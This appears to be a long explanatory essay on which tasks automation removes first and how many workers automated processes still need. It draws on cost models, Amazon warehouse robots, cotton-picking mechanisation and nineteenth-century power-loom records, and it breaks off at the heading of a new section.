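# The order in which automation removes jobs while robots are still limited

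## Tasks, manual labour and the meaning of full automation

Automation is the transfer of a task from a person to a machine or a program. Over more than two centuries, it has reached some tasks early, while others have stayed with people long after engineers first tried to build machines for them. In the 2020s, software began to do large parts of office work, such as reviewing documents and writing code, while most cleaning, building, repair and packing still needed a person on site. The order in which tasks are automated affects output, wages and the kind of work people do. It is easier to follow by looking at the tasks within jobs than at whole jobs.

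### A warehouse job, taken apart

A job is made up of tasks, which are single activities such as fitting a part or checking an invoice. In a large warehouse, people and machines handle the same goods minutes apart. *Behind the scenes of Amazon’s automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) describes employees working alongside robots, movable shelves and packing machines at Amazon's site in Kent, Washington, which can handle a million parcels a day.

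Stowing means putting newly arrived goods on warehouse shelves. At Amazon, the shelves are four-sided fabric bookcases that small mobile robots carry to stations at the edge of the storage area, so nobody has to walk the aisles. At the station, a worker takes an item out of a plastic tote, looks it over, finds a gap, pushes the neighbouring items aside and slides the new one in behind elastic bands. Workers were still doing this by hand more than 14 billion times a year when *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) described a robot station that takes over part of the job. A person still empties the totes, checks each item for damage and holds back anything the robot cannot take, such as liquids. The station's cameras scan the shelf, a program matches a waiting item to a gap, one device pulls the elastic bands apart, and a robot arm makes room with a thin metal plank and pushes the item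 in. One person feeds three stations. The engineers designed the system to stow 80 percent of the warehouse's items, at 300 an hour, and it made over 500,000 stows in a working warehouse.

Machines took over parts of the stower's job in stages. They took over carrying first and then began to take over inserting. Unpacking and checking stayed with people, partly because people are good at noticing an open box or an expired date. New tasks also appeared, since somebody has to clear jams and restart equipment. Stenlund (2026), in *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*, reports the same change at an Amazon warehouse in Tracy, California, where hundreds of robots move goods, sort parcels and shift trailers while the staff do more monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting. The content of jobs can change in this way even as the number of workers per parcel falls.

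The economist Joshua Gans warns against using the share of a job that machines can't do to predict how many jobs will be left. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, he discusses a remark made in May 2026 by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that if machines do nine tenths of a job, everyone will do the other tenth. A lawyer freed from document review might spend the day on strategy and attract more clients, or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers. Estimates of exposure, meaning how much of a job current technology could do, are useful for identifying where work may change, but not for forecasting job losses.

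### Partial and full automation

Automation is partial when some tasks in a process still need people, and full when none do. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, argues that this difference is critical, even when automation is nearly complete. In the nineteenth century, machines took over 98 percent of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs rose because cloth became cheaper and people bought far more of it. If machines had taken over the last 2 percent as well, there would have been no work left for weavers, however much demand grew.

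Full automation of an occupation has been very rare. Bessen checked which of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 United States census still existed in 2010. Many had disappeared, but automation was the main reason only for elevator operators. Boardinghouse keepers disappeared because demand fell, and telegraph operators because the telegraph became obsolete. This count has limits, since an occupation can keep its title and lose most of its workers, and the record ends well before programs could write competently. Still, it shows that the heavy automation of those sixty years was almost entirely partial. Forecasters have also expected full automation too soon. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne classed 37 occupations, including accountants and couriers, as fully automatable with the technology of the day. Three years later Bessen could not find one that had been fully automated, though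 three years is a short test.

Moving a task to the customer is not automation. An airline kiosk, for example, shifts some of the ticket agent's work to the traveller. "Full automation" means little unless the process is specified. Amazon's arm inserts an item without anyone touching it, so that step is fully automated, but a person still has to feed the station around the arm, and the building needs technicians. Similarly, a lift that runs without an operator still needs a mechanic occasionally.

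### Routine tasks and written rules

For about twenty years, most economists studying which tasks machines can take over started from the account of computers in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). The paper calls a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules written by a programmer. Moving a windshield into place on an assembly line is routine in this sense. Driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque are not, because people do these things without being able to state the rules they follow. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "we can know more than we can tell". Combining this distinction with the older one between manual work and work with information gives four categories of task, each with its own prediction.

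| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive (analytic and interactive) | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace much of the labour. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing. Computers make the workers more productive. |
| Manual | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace much of the labour. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers make little difference either way. |

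To test the predictions, Autor and colleagues scored American occupations using a government dictionary of job requirements and tracked the mix of tasks from 1960 to 1998, on a scale where the 1960 average is 50. By 1998, nonroutine interactive work had risen to 62 and nonroutine analytic work to 59, while routine cognitive work had fallen to 44. Routine manual work rose until about 1980, then fell to 49. The industries that adopted computers fastest also shifted furthest away from routine tasks, as the theory predicts. Nonroutine manual work fell to 41, but its steepest decline came in the 1960s, too early for computers to be a likely cause.

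More tasks belong in the routine column than it seems, because engineers can change the surroundings instead of improving the machine. Autor and colleagues credit this point to Herbert Simon, who observed in 1960 that control over the environment can substitute for flexibility. For example, windshields on an assembly line always arrive in the same place, and Amazon's mobile robots travel over a floor marked out for them. A machine also doesn't have to work the way a person does. Cash machines took over much of bank tellers' work without being able to check a signature or make conversation.

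Both rows of the grid are poor guides to the 2020s. Medical diagnosis and legal writing were supposed to be safe because nobody could write out the rules, but a language model learns from examples instead. The 2003 paper allowed for this, noting that neural networks were under development and had so far played little part. The grid also classes "picking or sorting" as routine. The steps do repeat, but a robot in Amazon's warehouse has to handle more than a million different products, packed tightly together behind elastic.

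### Work that needs a body

A different way of dividing tasks fits the present better. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025), an AI researcher and an economist, classify tasks only by whether they require a person or machine to be physically present. Everything manual in the 2003 grid counts as physical, and so do surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching, however much thought they take. The remaining tasks are those a person could do entirely through a screen.

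Physical work needs a body present to move, handle or attend to things or people. Manual labour is physical work done mainly with the hands and body, such as assembly, picking, cleaning, building and repair. Desk work consists entirely of handling information, so a person can do it remotely. Most jobs include both desk work and physical work. For example, a barrister drafts an argument at a desk and delivers it in a courtroom, and a teacher writes worksheets but also has to keep a classroom of children on task.

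Kording and Marinescu suggest that desk tasks make up a large share of all work, since 60 percent of workers could telework at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. That figure probably overstates the share of desk tasks, because people who worked from home for a few months may have put off tasks that had to be done in person. The evidence for separating desk tasks from physical ones is stronger. Usage records from two AI assistants, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, show that people use these tools less in transport, food preparation and healthcare support, and that the tools are less applicable there. The same division is the basis of an economic model in which software takes over desk tasks first and workers move towards physical ones.

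One difficulty is that tasks need a body for different reasons. A surgeon has to cut and stitch, which a good enough robot could in principle do. An advocate stands up in court largely because courts and clients expect it, and better robot hands would not change that expectation. Both reasons apply to teaching to some degree. Kording and Marinescu point out that pupils did worse during the lockdowns, and worst in districts that taught online. This is decent evidence that presence helped, at least compared with the remote lessons of that time.

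### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is that tasks people do without effort can be hard for machines, while tasks that strain people can be easy. Demanding desk work therefore need not be the last work to be automated. In the classic statement of the paradox, the roboticist Moravec (1988) wrote in *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

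Moravec (1991) writes in *The Universal Robot* that by the early 1970s programs could reason about as well and as fast as college freshmen. But when researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers, the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, if they succeeded at all. By 1991 a desk-sized computer could play chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a machine to find and move the pieces was complicated and unreliable. Moravec attributed this gap to evolution, because seeing and moving had been evolving for hundreds of millions of years and abstract thought for very little time.

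Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, makes the more cautious claim that a task's difficulty for people is at best a weak guide to its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but couldn't outline the cats in a photograph as well as a person can until the 2010s.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. He argues that many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers leave these out because they find them dull or hopeless, and the remaining tasks make it look as if what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. Computer vision was also a standard example of a problem that would stay hard, until deep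 learning (the training of large neural networks) brought rapid progress around 2012.

The objection is a good one against treating Moravec's paradox as a law of nature. It is weaker when applied to jobs, because the tasks are those employers pay people to do, not ones AI researchers chose. These tasks are still a selected set, since nobody is paid to do what people cannot do, and machines long ago took over much of what was easy for both. The remaining manual jobs are therefore bound to include many tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. That describes current work but does not predict when the next breakthrough will come. Moravec expected general-purpose robots that would clean bathrooms and fetch goods from warehouses to arrive between 2000 and 2010.

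### The order so far

For most of the history of automation, machines took over physical work before desk work, beginning with tasks that required strength or endless repetition. Farming employed about two in five American workers in 1900 and about one in fifty in 2000. The Jacquard loom of 1801 was already programmed with punched cards, and one surviving silk portrait took more than 10,000 of them. This machinery increased the demand for paperwork, and Autor and colleagues note that the number of clerks rose rapidly in the nineteenth century.

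The industrial robots that arrived in the 1960s were arms fixed in place, repeating a programmed motion on parts that came to them in a known position. In 1991 they cost as much as houses, by Moravec's account, and paid for themselves in only a few uses, such as spray painting, spot welding cars and assembling electronics.

Office computers reversed the effect on clerks. As the real price of computing fell more than a trillionfold, programs took over the repetitive work of bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators, but not the work that required judgement or fluent language. Then in November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers in ordinary prose. It was followed by agents, which are language models that carry out a series of steps on a computer without a person directing each one. As a result, requiring judgement or fluent language no longer reliably protects a task from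 automation.

The manual labour of the 2020s is thus what two centuries of mechanisation left behind, which is some reason to expect it to be hard to automate. But the person at Amazon's stowing station spends the shift lifting things out of a tote and setting them on a belt, which a small child could do, if clumsily. Why does that still take human hands? And if engineers find a way to replace them, what will people do in a warehouse, or an economy, that no longer requires their labour for production?

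## Which tasks are automated first

A robot that can lift an item out of a tote will replace a stower only if the warehouse also finds it cheaper than the person. That depends on wages, the robot's price and how many hours a day there is work for it, as well as on engineering.

### The cost condition

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the comparison in a simple form. Suppose that either a person or a machine can do a task, and that the result is the same either way. A worker costs w a year and completes ψl units of the task in that time (ψ, the Greek letter psi, stands for productivity). A machine rents for r a year and completes ψk units. One unit then costs w/ψl when a person does it and r/ψk when a machine does it. A firm that wants the lower cost uses the machine when r/ψk is no more than w/ψl, and turning both fractions over gives the rule:

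ψk/r ≥ ψl/w

Machines take over a task once a dollar spent on them gets at least as much done as a dollar spent on wages. A machine that works at half a person's pace will therefore replace the person if it rents for less than half the wage. Employers won't use a machine that is ten times as fast as a person if it costs twenty times as much. A task can become automated because wages rise, or because machines get cheaper or more capable.

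At the boundary, a task costs the same whether a machine or a person does it, so a firm that switches then saves nothing at first. It gains later if the machine keeps improving faster than people do.

### A robot station at $45,000 a year

Suppose a packing station with a robot arm costs $45,000 a year, including repairs, power and a share of the purchase price. A worker on one shift also costs $45,000 a year. The arm works at 30 percent of human speed but can run three shifts, so it does 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of a worker's output. That output is worth 0.9 × $45,000 = $40,500 in wages. The warehouse would lose $4,500 a year on the station, so it doesn't buy one. Changing one or two of these numbers can reverse the decision.

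| Arm's speed | Shifts | Wage per shift-year | Workers replaced | Wages saved | Gain or loss on a $45,000 station |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | $45,000 | 0.9 | $40,500 | −$4,500 |
| 40% | 3 | $45,000 | 1.2 | $54,000 | +$9,000 |
| 30% | 3 | $55,000 | 0.9 | $49,500 | +$4,500 |
| 40% | 1 | $45,000 | 0.4 | $18,000 | −$27,000 |
| 40% | 3 | $15,000 | 1.2 | $18,000 | −$27,000 |

At the original wage, the station breaks even at a third of human speed. Engineers could triple the arm's speed from 10 to 30 percent of human speed without affecting anybody's job, and then one more small gain would make it worth buying in every three-shift warehouse that pays these wages. That earlier improvements did not affect employment is therefore weak evidence that the next one won't. A warehouse with a single shift would need an arm as fast as a person. These calculations assume that the station runs unattended.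 Paying somebody to spend a tenth of every shift clearing jams would cost $13,500 a year and turn the faster arm's gain into a loss.

The last row of the table is why the same machine can be profitable in one country and not in another. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge whether current technology could feasibly take over a significant part of each of 18,797 tasks under the conditions of each of 124 economies. In 43 percent of the judgements for low-income countries, the task was exposed to automation under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 7 percent for high-income countries. Physical work made up about 5 percent of the exposed tasks in the poorest countries and 25 percent in the richest. Low pay is probably only part of the reason, since poorer countries also have less machinery and fewer digital records. The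 judgements are a model's opinions, though its scores for physical work in manufacturing are higher for countries that use more industrial robots.

The price of the machine seems to matter much less for software. Anthropic (2025) compared what its business customers paid to run Claude on different tasks with how much they used it for each. Tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs cost over 50 percent more to run than sales tasks, but they dominated use. Anthropic concludes that cost is immaterial to which tasks businesses automate with Claude. That fits the rule, because when r is tiny compared with the pay it saves, even a large percentage difference in r hardly changes which tasks are worth automating, and the choice depends on what the software can do. The same percentage difference would matter much more for a robot arm that costs as much as a worker.

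### Scale and fixed cost

The rule treats a machine as something a firm can rent by the unit, but a firm pays much of the cost of automation before the machine does any work. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) calculates the effect on computer vision, the use of programs to interpret images, at the prices of the early 2020s. In one example, a small bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 each, and about 6 percent of their work is checking that the ingredients haven't spoiled. A camera that did this perfectly would save some $14,000 a year. The paper estimates that a production-ready vision system would cost $1.765 million to build and about $243,000 a year to maintain. Over five years, that averages almost $600,000 a year before any spending on data or computing, so around forty such bakeries would have to share one system to break even.

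Svanberg and colleagues call the break-even point the minimum viable scale. They estimated it for 414 visual tasks in American businesses and found that if each firm automated separately, it would be profitable to automate tasks accounting for only 23 percent of the pay for this work. If a single system did each task for the whole country, the share would rise to 88 percent. With free data, free computing and a small engineering team, but each firm still automating separately, it would reach only 49 percent, because most firms have so little of any one task. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9 percent of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

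*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, allows for systems that do only part of a task. It starts from the finding that accuracy gets more expensive the closer a system comes to perfection. It then estimates the labour saved from how much uncertainty the system leaves for a person to resolve. For a simple yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a part has a defect, a small system saves 80 percent of the labour. A system with four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times the size saves 91 percent. A firm stops improving its system when the next gain in accuracy would cost more than the labour it saves, and a person does the rest of the task.

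In this version, firms working alone would find it worthwhile to automate 10.8 percent of visual tasks, measured by pay, mostly through partial automation. If all the firms in an industry group shared their systems, the figure would be 96.7 percent. The exact percentages depend on the model, since the two papers' firm-level figures differ by a factor of two, but sharing raises the figure sharply in both. Li and colleagues present partial automation as often the long-run outcome and not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their results fit that claim only when systems stay inside single firms. With one system for the whole economy, full automation is worthwhile for 95.8 percent of visual tasks, again measured by pay.

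Svanberg and colleagues doubted that firms would share the cost of developing a system, because vendors have to win over customers one at a time and companies guard their data. Much of this sharing has since happened for language, because the developer pays to train a general model and a small firm pays only for what it uses. The paper had noted that language carries over from one setting to another better than vision does. Firms that use robots can share only part of the cost. A second bakery can run the same program for almost nothing extra, but it needs its own robot arm. That difference alone would tend to lead to desk work being automated before manual labour.

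### Training and engineering difficulty

Pay depends partly on how long a job takes to learn, which has little to do with how hard the job is to automate. In *Rise of the Machines*, Feng and Graetz (2015) base a model on this difference, which is Moravec's paradox applied to pay. Bookkeeping, for example, takes years to learn but is easy to automate, while waiting at tables takes little training but is hard to automate. When two tasks are equally hard to automate, firms automate the one that needs more training, because its workers are paid more.

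One example is fast food. Making a burger takes a few simple steps in a controlled kitchen, and a machine could do it by 2013, yet restaurants kept hiring people. Meanwhile, manufacturers were automating assembly work that was arguably harder. In the model, restaurants keep hiring because fast-food workers need almost no training and so cost little. Scale could also explain the pattern, since a restaurant makes far fewer burgers than a factory makes parts.

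The model also predicts which tasks will disappear from within a job. Warehouse workers used to need some training to decide where to store goods so that someone could find them again. Software took over that decision and began sending instructions to workers' hand-held devices, leaving people to walk, recognise objects and lift them. In American data for 1971 and 2008, Feng and Graetz found that occupations that had needed a moderate amount of training lost employment share, and that the training they required fell on average. Occupations that had needed the least or most training saw no such fall. The journal version, *Training Requirements, Automation, and Job Polarisation* (Feng and Graetz, 2020), again supports the model with American data. This is reasonable evidence for the pattern, although trade and changes in demand can also reduce employment in the middle group.

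In this account, lawyers and researchers were safe because their work was hard to automate, even though their long training was always a reason to replace them. When language models made drafting and legal research easier to automate, high pay became an incentive to do so.

### Data

The technical difficulty of automating a task now depends heavily on how many recorded examples of it exist. Written work leaves a record in emails, contracts and customer-service chats. Svanberg and colleagues point out that people do many visual tasks without being filmed, and much packing, cleaning and repair also goes unrecorded. Even when recordings exist, a firm may not want to share them with the company that builds the model.

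*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) adds data to the cost rule. In the model, a machine's productivity at a task, ψk, grows with the data available on that task, raised to a power η between 0 and 1, so each extra batch of data helps less than the one before. If η were one half, doubling productivity would take four times the data. Each unit of output adds to the stock of data, so production makes machines more productive. For example, every journey by a self-driving car yields recordings for training.

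Data from one task can also help machines do a similar one. In the model, a core of tasks that supply data to one another is automated quickly, while a periphery that receives little of this data stays with people for much longer. If chains of similar tasks connect every task to every other, machines eventually take over nearly all of them. However, in the version with a fixed stock of machines and no data sharing between tasks, the share of tasks left to people shrinks more and more slowly. Machines could do these last tasks, but people keep them because machines still cost more.

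This is theory, and it depends on what the paper calls a substantial assumption about how prediction errors translate into economic productivity. It also needs an exception for tasks that no machine can yet do, because machines can't generate data from work they haven't started. In desk work, AI companies get round this by paying lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce examples.

### Tasks that are hard to separate

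All these estimates treat a job as a set of tasks that a firm can remove one at a time. Svanberg and colleagues are careful to say "even if" the bakery could separate inspection from the rest of its work. Often it couldn't, because a baker notices bad flour while weighing it. Checking takes the five bakers a minute or two at a time and adds up to about a third of one person's time, so automating it would not let the bakery dismiss anyone. The bakery would gain only if the bakers used the spare minutes for something useful.

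At Amazon's stowing station, the person who unpacks each item also checks it, so if a robot only lifted the items, someone would still have to stand there and check them. Carrying shelves to the station was easier to automate separately, because each shelf arrives as a complete unit and the next step is the same however it got there.

Sometimes a firm can make a task separable by changing what surrounds it. That can take decades, as it did on American cotton farms.

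### Cotton in the United States

Tractors began arriving in Georgia's cotton fields in the 1930s, but mechanical pickers came only decades later, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia. Ploughing, planting and cultivating all involve pulling a tool along a row, which a worker could do much faster with a tractor. Around Corpus Christi in Texas, one man planted about 36 acres a day with a tractor and a four-row planter, compared with about 14 with four horses and a two-row planter. A picker, by contrast, had to pull the lint from the open bolls, keep leaves and dirt out of it, and come back once or twice as more bolls ripened.

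Cotton farms therefore still needed many workers for the two or three months of harvest, even when a few could do the ploughing. Rain, wind or frost could ruin cotton that stood too long in the field. *Labor Markets, Regional Diversity, and Cotton Harvest Mechanization* (Heinicke and Grove, 2005) argues that southern sharecropping worked partly as insurance against such losses. Families who farmed a plot for a share of the crop lived beside the fields, so they were there when the cotton opened. Growers in the drier West relied on local day labourers, migrant crews and Mexican contract workers.

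Inventors had been trying to mechanise cotton picking since the mid-nineteenth century. Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton* describes a 1924 contest near Dallas between one experienced field hand and a suction machine with four hoses, each needing a man to guide it. After an hour the field hand was more than 50 yards ahead, with cleaner cotton. The machine failed on capability alone, since four men using it did less than one man picking by hand. Between 1928 and 1932, engineers at the University of California tested another type, which stripped the bolls from the plant. Tavernetti and Miller recount that the engineers concluded it couldn't compete with hand labour, because it lost cotton in the field, lowered the grade of the rest and cost too much.

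Changes in wages then shifted cotton picking back to hand labor and later toward machines. One manufacturer made about 500 horse-drawn cotton strippers in 1931, but the Depression left so many people looking for work that growers went back to hiring workers. During the Second World War, the real pay of cotton pickers more than doubled, and it stayed high afterwards. In 1948, International Harvester began commercial production of a machine that pulled the lint from the plant with moistened, barbed, rotating spindles.

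Every grower could buy the machine, but it was not profitable everywhere. Heinicke and Grove found that machine picking was cheaper than hand picking in the West by the end of the 1940s, but not in the South until the late 1950s. Hand picking cost less in the South, and machines there stood idle more. Their later article, *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (2008), puts a western machine's working hours at four times those of a southern one, because the West had a longer season and less rain at harvest. Those extra hours had the same effect as the extra shifts at the robot station. In California's San Joaquin Valley in 1949, the machine was also profitable only for growers with about 100 acres of cotton or more.

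Adoption followed costs fairly closely. Machines were picking a tenth of the cotton crop in the average western state by 1951, in the Mississippi Delta states by 1953 and in the Southeast by 1960. Some historians blamed the South's delay on its social order, in which landowners felt obliged to employ their tenants and black workers had poor schooling. Heinicke and Grove disagree, because the Delta had the same social order as the Southeast but adopted the machine seven years earlier. They add that once the Southeast began, it moved faster than anywhere else, going from 10 to 90 percent in nine years, while the country as a whole took about sixteen.

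In California the change was even quicker. Tavernetti and Miller report that machines picked under 10 percent of the state's cotton in 1948 and 67 percent in 1952. The number of harvest workers at the peak of the season fell from 117,800 to 80,000, although the area under cotton grew by almost three quarters. For the country as a whole, Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting* reports that labour fell from 125 hours per acre to 25. The machines relied on changes to the crop rather than on picking the way people did. Breeders developed plants that carried their bolls higher and ripened all at once, so that one pass was enough, and growers sprayed the fields to make the leaves drop before harvest. These changes largely removed the need to select which bolls to pick, which had been part of every picker's work.

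### Whether costly labour goes first

Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks next in line for automation take up, on average, at least as much labour as the typical task that people still do. Their estimates of how much automation has contributed to growth depend on this assumption. It concerns the total labour a task takes, which is large when people are slow at it, whereas Feng and Graetz's claim is about highly paid labour. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, which implies that the tasks people are slowest at should be automated early, but they leave testing the assumption to future work. As Narayanan objects, nobody has tested the paradox either, which weakens the defence.

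Cotton gives mixed support to Jones and Tonetti's assumption. Growers mechanised picking after ploughing and cultivation, which doesn't fit the assumption, because the harvester removed 100 of the 125 hours of labour spent on an acre, according to Living History Farm. The spread of the picker between regions fits better, since the West had more expensive hand labour and adopted the machine first. Cotton is only one crop, so it can't refute a claim about averages. A proper test would need the hours that people spent on many tasks just before machines took them over.

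By this rule, the assumption should fail when machines' capability varies much more between tasks than wages do. Pay rarely differs between two occupations by more than a factor of about ten, while a dollar spent on a machine can buy anything from no output to thousands of times what it buys from a person. Svanberg and colleagues calculate that a processor renting for 34 cents an hour could classify almost 14,000 images a second, whereas in 1924 no sum of money would have bought a machine that picked cotton well. Differences that large determine which tasks are automated first, and wages matter only between tasks that machines do about equally well. Surgeons earn far more than people who answer customers' emails, but software began answering emails first because that work has millions of recorded examples and requires no physical skill.

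Most manual labour is a poor candidate for early automation on both comparisons, because the pay is modest and machines are still slow at it. If robots come to handle objects well, then by the rule, large sites in high-wage countries that work around the clock would change first. Small firms that run a single shift and do small amounts of many different tasks would change much later, even if they could buy the same robot.

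## How many people an automated process still needs

A site that buys robots still needs people to look after them. How many it needs depends mainly on how often the machines stop and how long a person takes to get each one running again. Nineteenth-century cotton mills left detailed records of both.

### Weavers and power looms

Weavers make cloth by passing a crosswise thread, the weft, over and under lengthwise threads, the warp. A handloom weaver raised some of the warp threads, threw a shuttle carrying the weft through the opening, and beat the new thread against the cloth already made. The weaver also let out fresh warp and wound up the finished cloth. American mills began using power looms in 1814. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, explains that the first power looms took over all five motions, so a skilled weaver could generally tend two looms instead of one.

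Weavers kept the tasks that the loom couldn't do. The shuttle held a bobbin with only a few minutes' supply of yarn. When the yarn ran out, the weaver stopped the loom, swapped in a full shuttle and restarted the loom, then refilled the empty shuttle while the loom ran. Weavers also tied broken threads. Until an automatic version appeared in 1825, they reset the devices that held the cloth to its full width, and until 1835 they adjusted the tension of the warp. Sometimes a shuttle stuck in the cloth and the loom broke hundreds of threads at once. Repairing them took about 50 minutes, even with helpers.

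Changing bobbins was the most frequent interruption. Feller (1966), in *The Draper Loom in New England Textiles, 1894–1914*, reports that it happened at least once every eight minutes on each loom and usually limited a weaver to about six looms. With six looms, one ran out of yarn about every 80 seconds. The Northrop loom, which changed its own bobbins, reached American mills in 1895, but it was expensive and made up only 6.5 percent of the looms in use by 1899.

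Even without it, a weaver in 1902 produced over 25 times as much cloth an hour as a weaver a century earlier. Each weaver ran seven or eight looms instead of one, and each loom produced almost four times as much.

Some of the inventions behind this increase only detected faults in the weaving. The weft fork, which American mills adopted widely in the 1870s, stopped the loom when the weft broke or ran out. Before then, the loom kept running until the weaver noticed, and the weaver had to wind it back, sometimes through hundreds of passes of the shuttle. Weavers with more looms took longer to notice. Bessen roughly estimates that the weft fork made weavers about 40 percent more efficient. A similar device for the warp was less useful on coarse cloth, because someone had to pass every warp thread through a loop beforehand, which added nearly as much labour elsewhere in the mill as the device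 saved at the loom.

### Machines per worker

Suppose that every machine in a room runs for a fixed time and then stops until a worker has dealt with it. One full cycle lasts as long as the running time plus the handling time, and in each cycle the machine takes up only the handling time of the worker's day. The number of machines that one worker can keep running is therefore:

machines per worker = (running time between stops + handling time) / handling time

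If a machine runs for 60 minutes and takes 3 minutes to restart, one worker can look after 63/3 = 21 machines. With the stops evenly staggered, the worker finishes restarting the last machine just as the first one stops again. The worker has idle time with fewer than 21 machines, and any beyond 21 add nothing to output because some machines are always waiting to be restarted. Bessen's model of weaving reaches the same balance point when stops are regular.

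If engineers double the running time to 120 minutes, the number of machines one attendant can tend rises from 21 to 123/3 = 41. Halving the handling time to a minute and a half instead has the same effect. Either change would cut the attendants on duty in a building with 1,000 machines from 48 to 25.

Each further improvement saves less money. At the packing station in the earlier example, clearing jams took a tenth of a worker's shift, or one worker per ten machines, and cost $13,500 a year. At 21 machines per worker, the cost would be about $6,400 per station, and at 41 about $3,300. Once machines rarely stop, a firm gains little from making them stop even less often, though doing so may still eliminate the remaining attendants' jobs.

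Running the machines faster doesn't necessarily save labour. A loom empties its bobbin after a certain length of yarn, so at twice the speed it stops twice as often. In the example, the running time would fall to 30 minutes and one worker could tend only 11 machines. Each machine would do twice as much while running, and the output per worker would be the same. For the same total output, the firm would need fewer machines but just as many workers. To save labour, engineers have to increase the work a machine does between stops or shorten the stops.

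Workers also do some tasks while the machine runs, such as loading the spare shuttle. These tasks take the worker's time without stopping production, so they count in the formula's denominator but not its numerator. Most of the attendant's work at Amazon's stowing stations is of this kind, so one person can feed only three robots, no matter how rarely they jam.

With Bessen's estimates of task times, some of them measured on museum looms, this calculation gives a limit of between eight and nine looms per weaver at the Boott Mills in Lowell, Massachusetts, in 1876. Bobbin changes made up over 40 percent of the weaver's work, and without them the limit would have been nearly 15, which helps explain why inventors tried to automate that task. The mill actually gave its weavers an average of 5.7 looms each.

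### Random stops

One reason for the gap is that many stops are random. A bobbin runs out on schedule, but a thread can break at any moment. Sometimes three looms stop together and two have to wait for the weaver, and at other times they all run and the weaver has nothing to fix. The weaver can't use that idle time to make up the output lost while looms were waiting, because all the looms are already running.

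Irregular stops can greatly reduce the time machines spend running. Suppose the machines that run for 60 minutes and need 3 minutes of handling now vary randomly around these averages, in the way standard queueing models assume. A worker with 21 machines then keeps only about 17 running on average, compared with 20 when the stops are regular. On average, about three machines are waiting, although the worker is idle for an eighth of the shift. To keep the machines running 90 percent of the time, the firm could assign the worker at most 14.

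The best number of workers depends on what idle machines and idle workers cost. A mill with cheap looms and expensive weavers will let some looms stand idle. If a stopped machine blocks a whole production line, the firm may prefer to pay people to stand by. Workers who share a large group of machines lose less time than workers who each tend their own, because they are less likely to all be busy when a machine stops.

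Extra machines are still a poor substitute for workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is close to zero when more of one input can hardly make up for less of another. Bessen simulated looms with a mixture of regular and random stops and got values of 0.09 to 0.15. Monthly records from a Lowell mill gave 0.14. Unskilled wages rose by a factor of 2.3 during the century while the cost of a loom stayed about the same. With an elasticity this low, that accounts for only a 12 percent increase in looms per weaver. The actual increase was sevenfold, so the rest had to come from looms that needed less attention or weavers who became better at tending them.

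### What the weavers learned

Bessen tested the second possibility with payroll records from one weaving room of the Lawrence Company in Lowell. The room had the same 144 looms from the 1830s to the 1850s. Between 1835 and 1855, the number of looms per weaver rose from 1.8 to 3.4, while output per loom fell only slightly, from 3.9 to 3.8 yards an hour.

Much of the change began in 1842, when a depression led the Lowell mills to try giving each weaver three looms instead of two. The weavers couldn't keep up at first, so the mills slowed the looms by about 15 percent. Within about a year and a half, each weaver was tending three looms at the old speed.

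The weavers had learned to anticipate problems, catch faults before they ruined much cloth, and plan the order in which they tended the looms. In terms of the formula, their skill made stops shorter and less frequent. A complete beginner might keep a loom running only 20 percent of the time.

Output per weaver in this room grew by 2.9 percent a year over the two decades. Bessen attributes 2.5 points of that to learning, at most 0.3 to inventions and other changes, and 0.1 to substituting looms for labour. Mills adopted unusually few new devices in these decades. Over the whole century, growth was 3.2 percent a year, of which learning contributed between 1.0 and 1.6 points and inventions most of the rest.

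The historians Caroline Ware and Hannah Josephson argued instead that the mills made the weavers work harder. Bessen replies that if effort were the cause, output should have peaked in June and July of 1842, when pay per yard was highest, before the mills cut it, but output rose only in early 1844. The lost output also matches what it cost to train new weavers on an extra loom. This is good evidence that the third loom required new skill, though it comes from one room in one mill, and the weavers may well have worked harder too.

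The mills could have tried this earlier, but Bessen calculates that it wouldn't have been profitable before 1842, because the cloth lost during training was worth more relative to wages and weavers tended to leave sooner. The number of machines per worker therefore depends partly on a firm's decisions about training, and a firm with high staff turnover may never reach the number its machines allow.

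### The Hand and Machine Labor study

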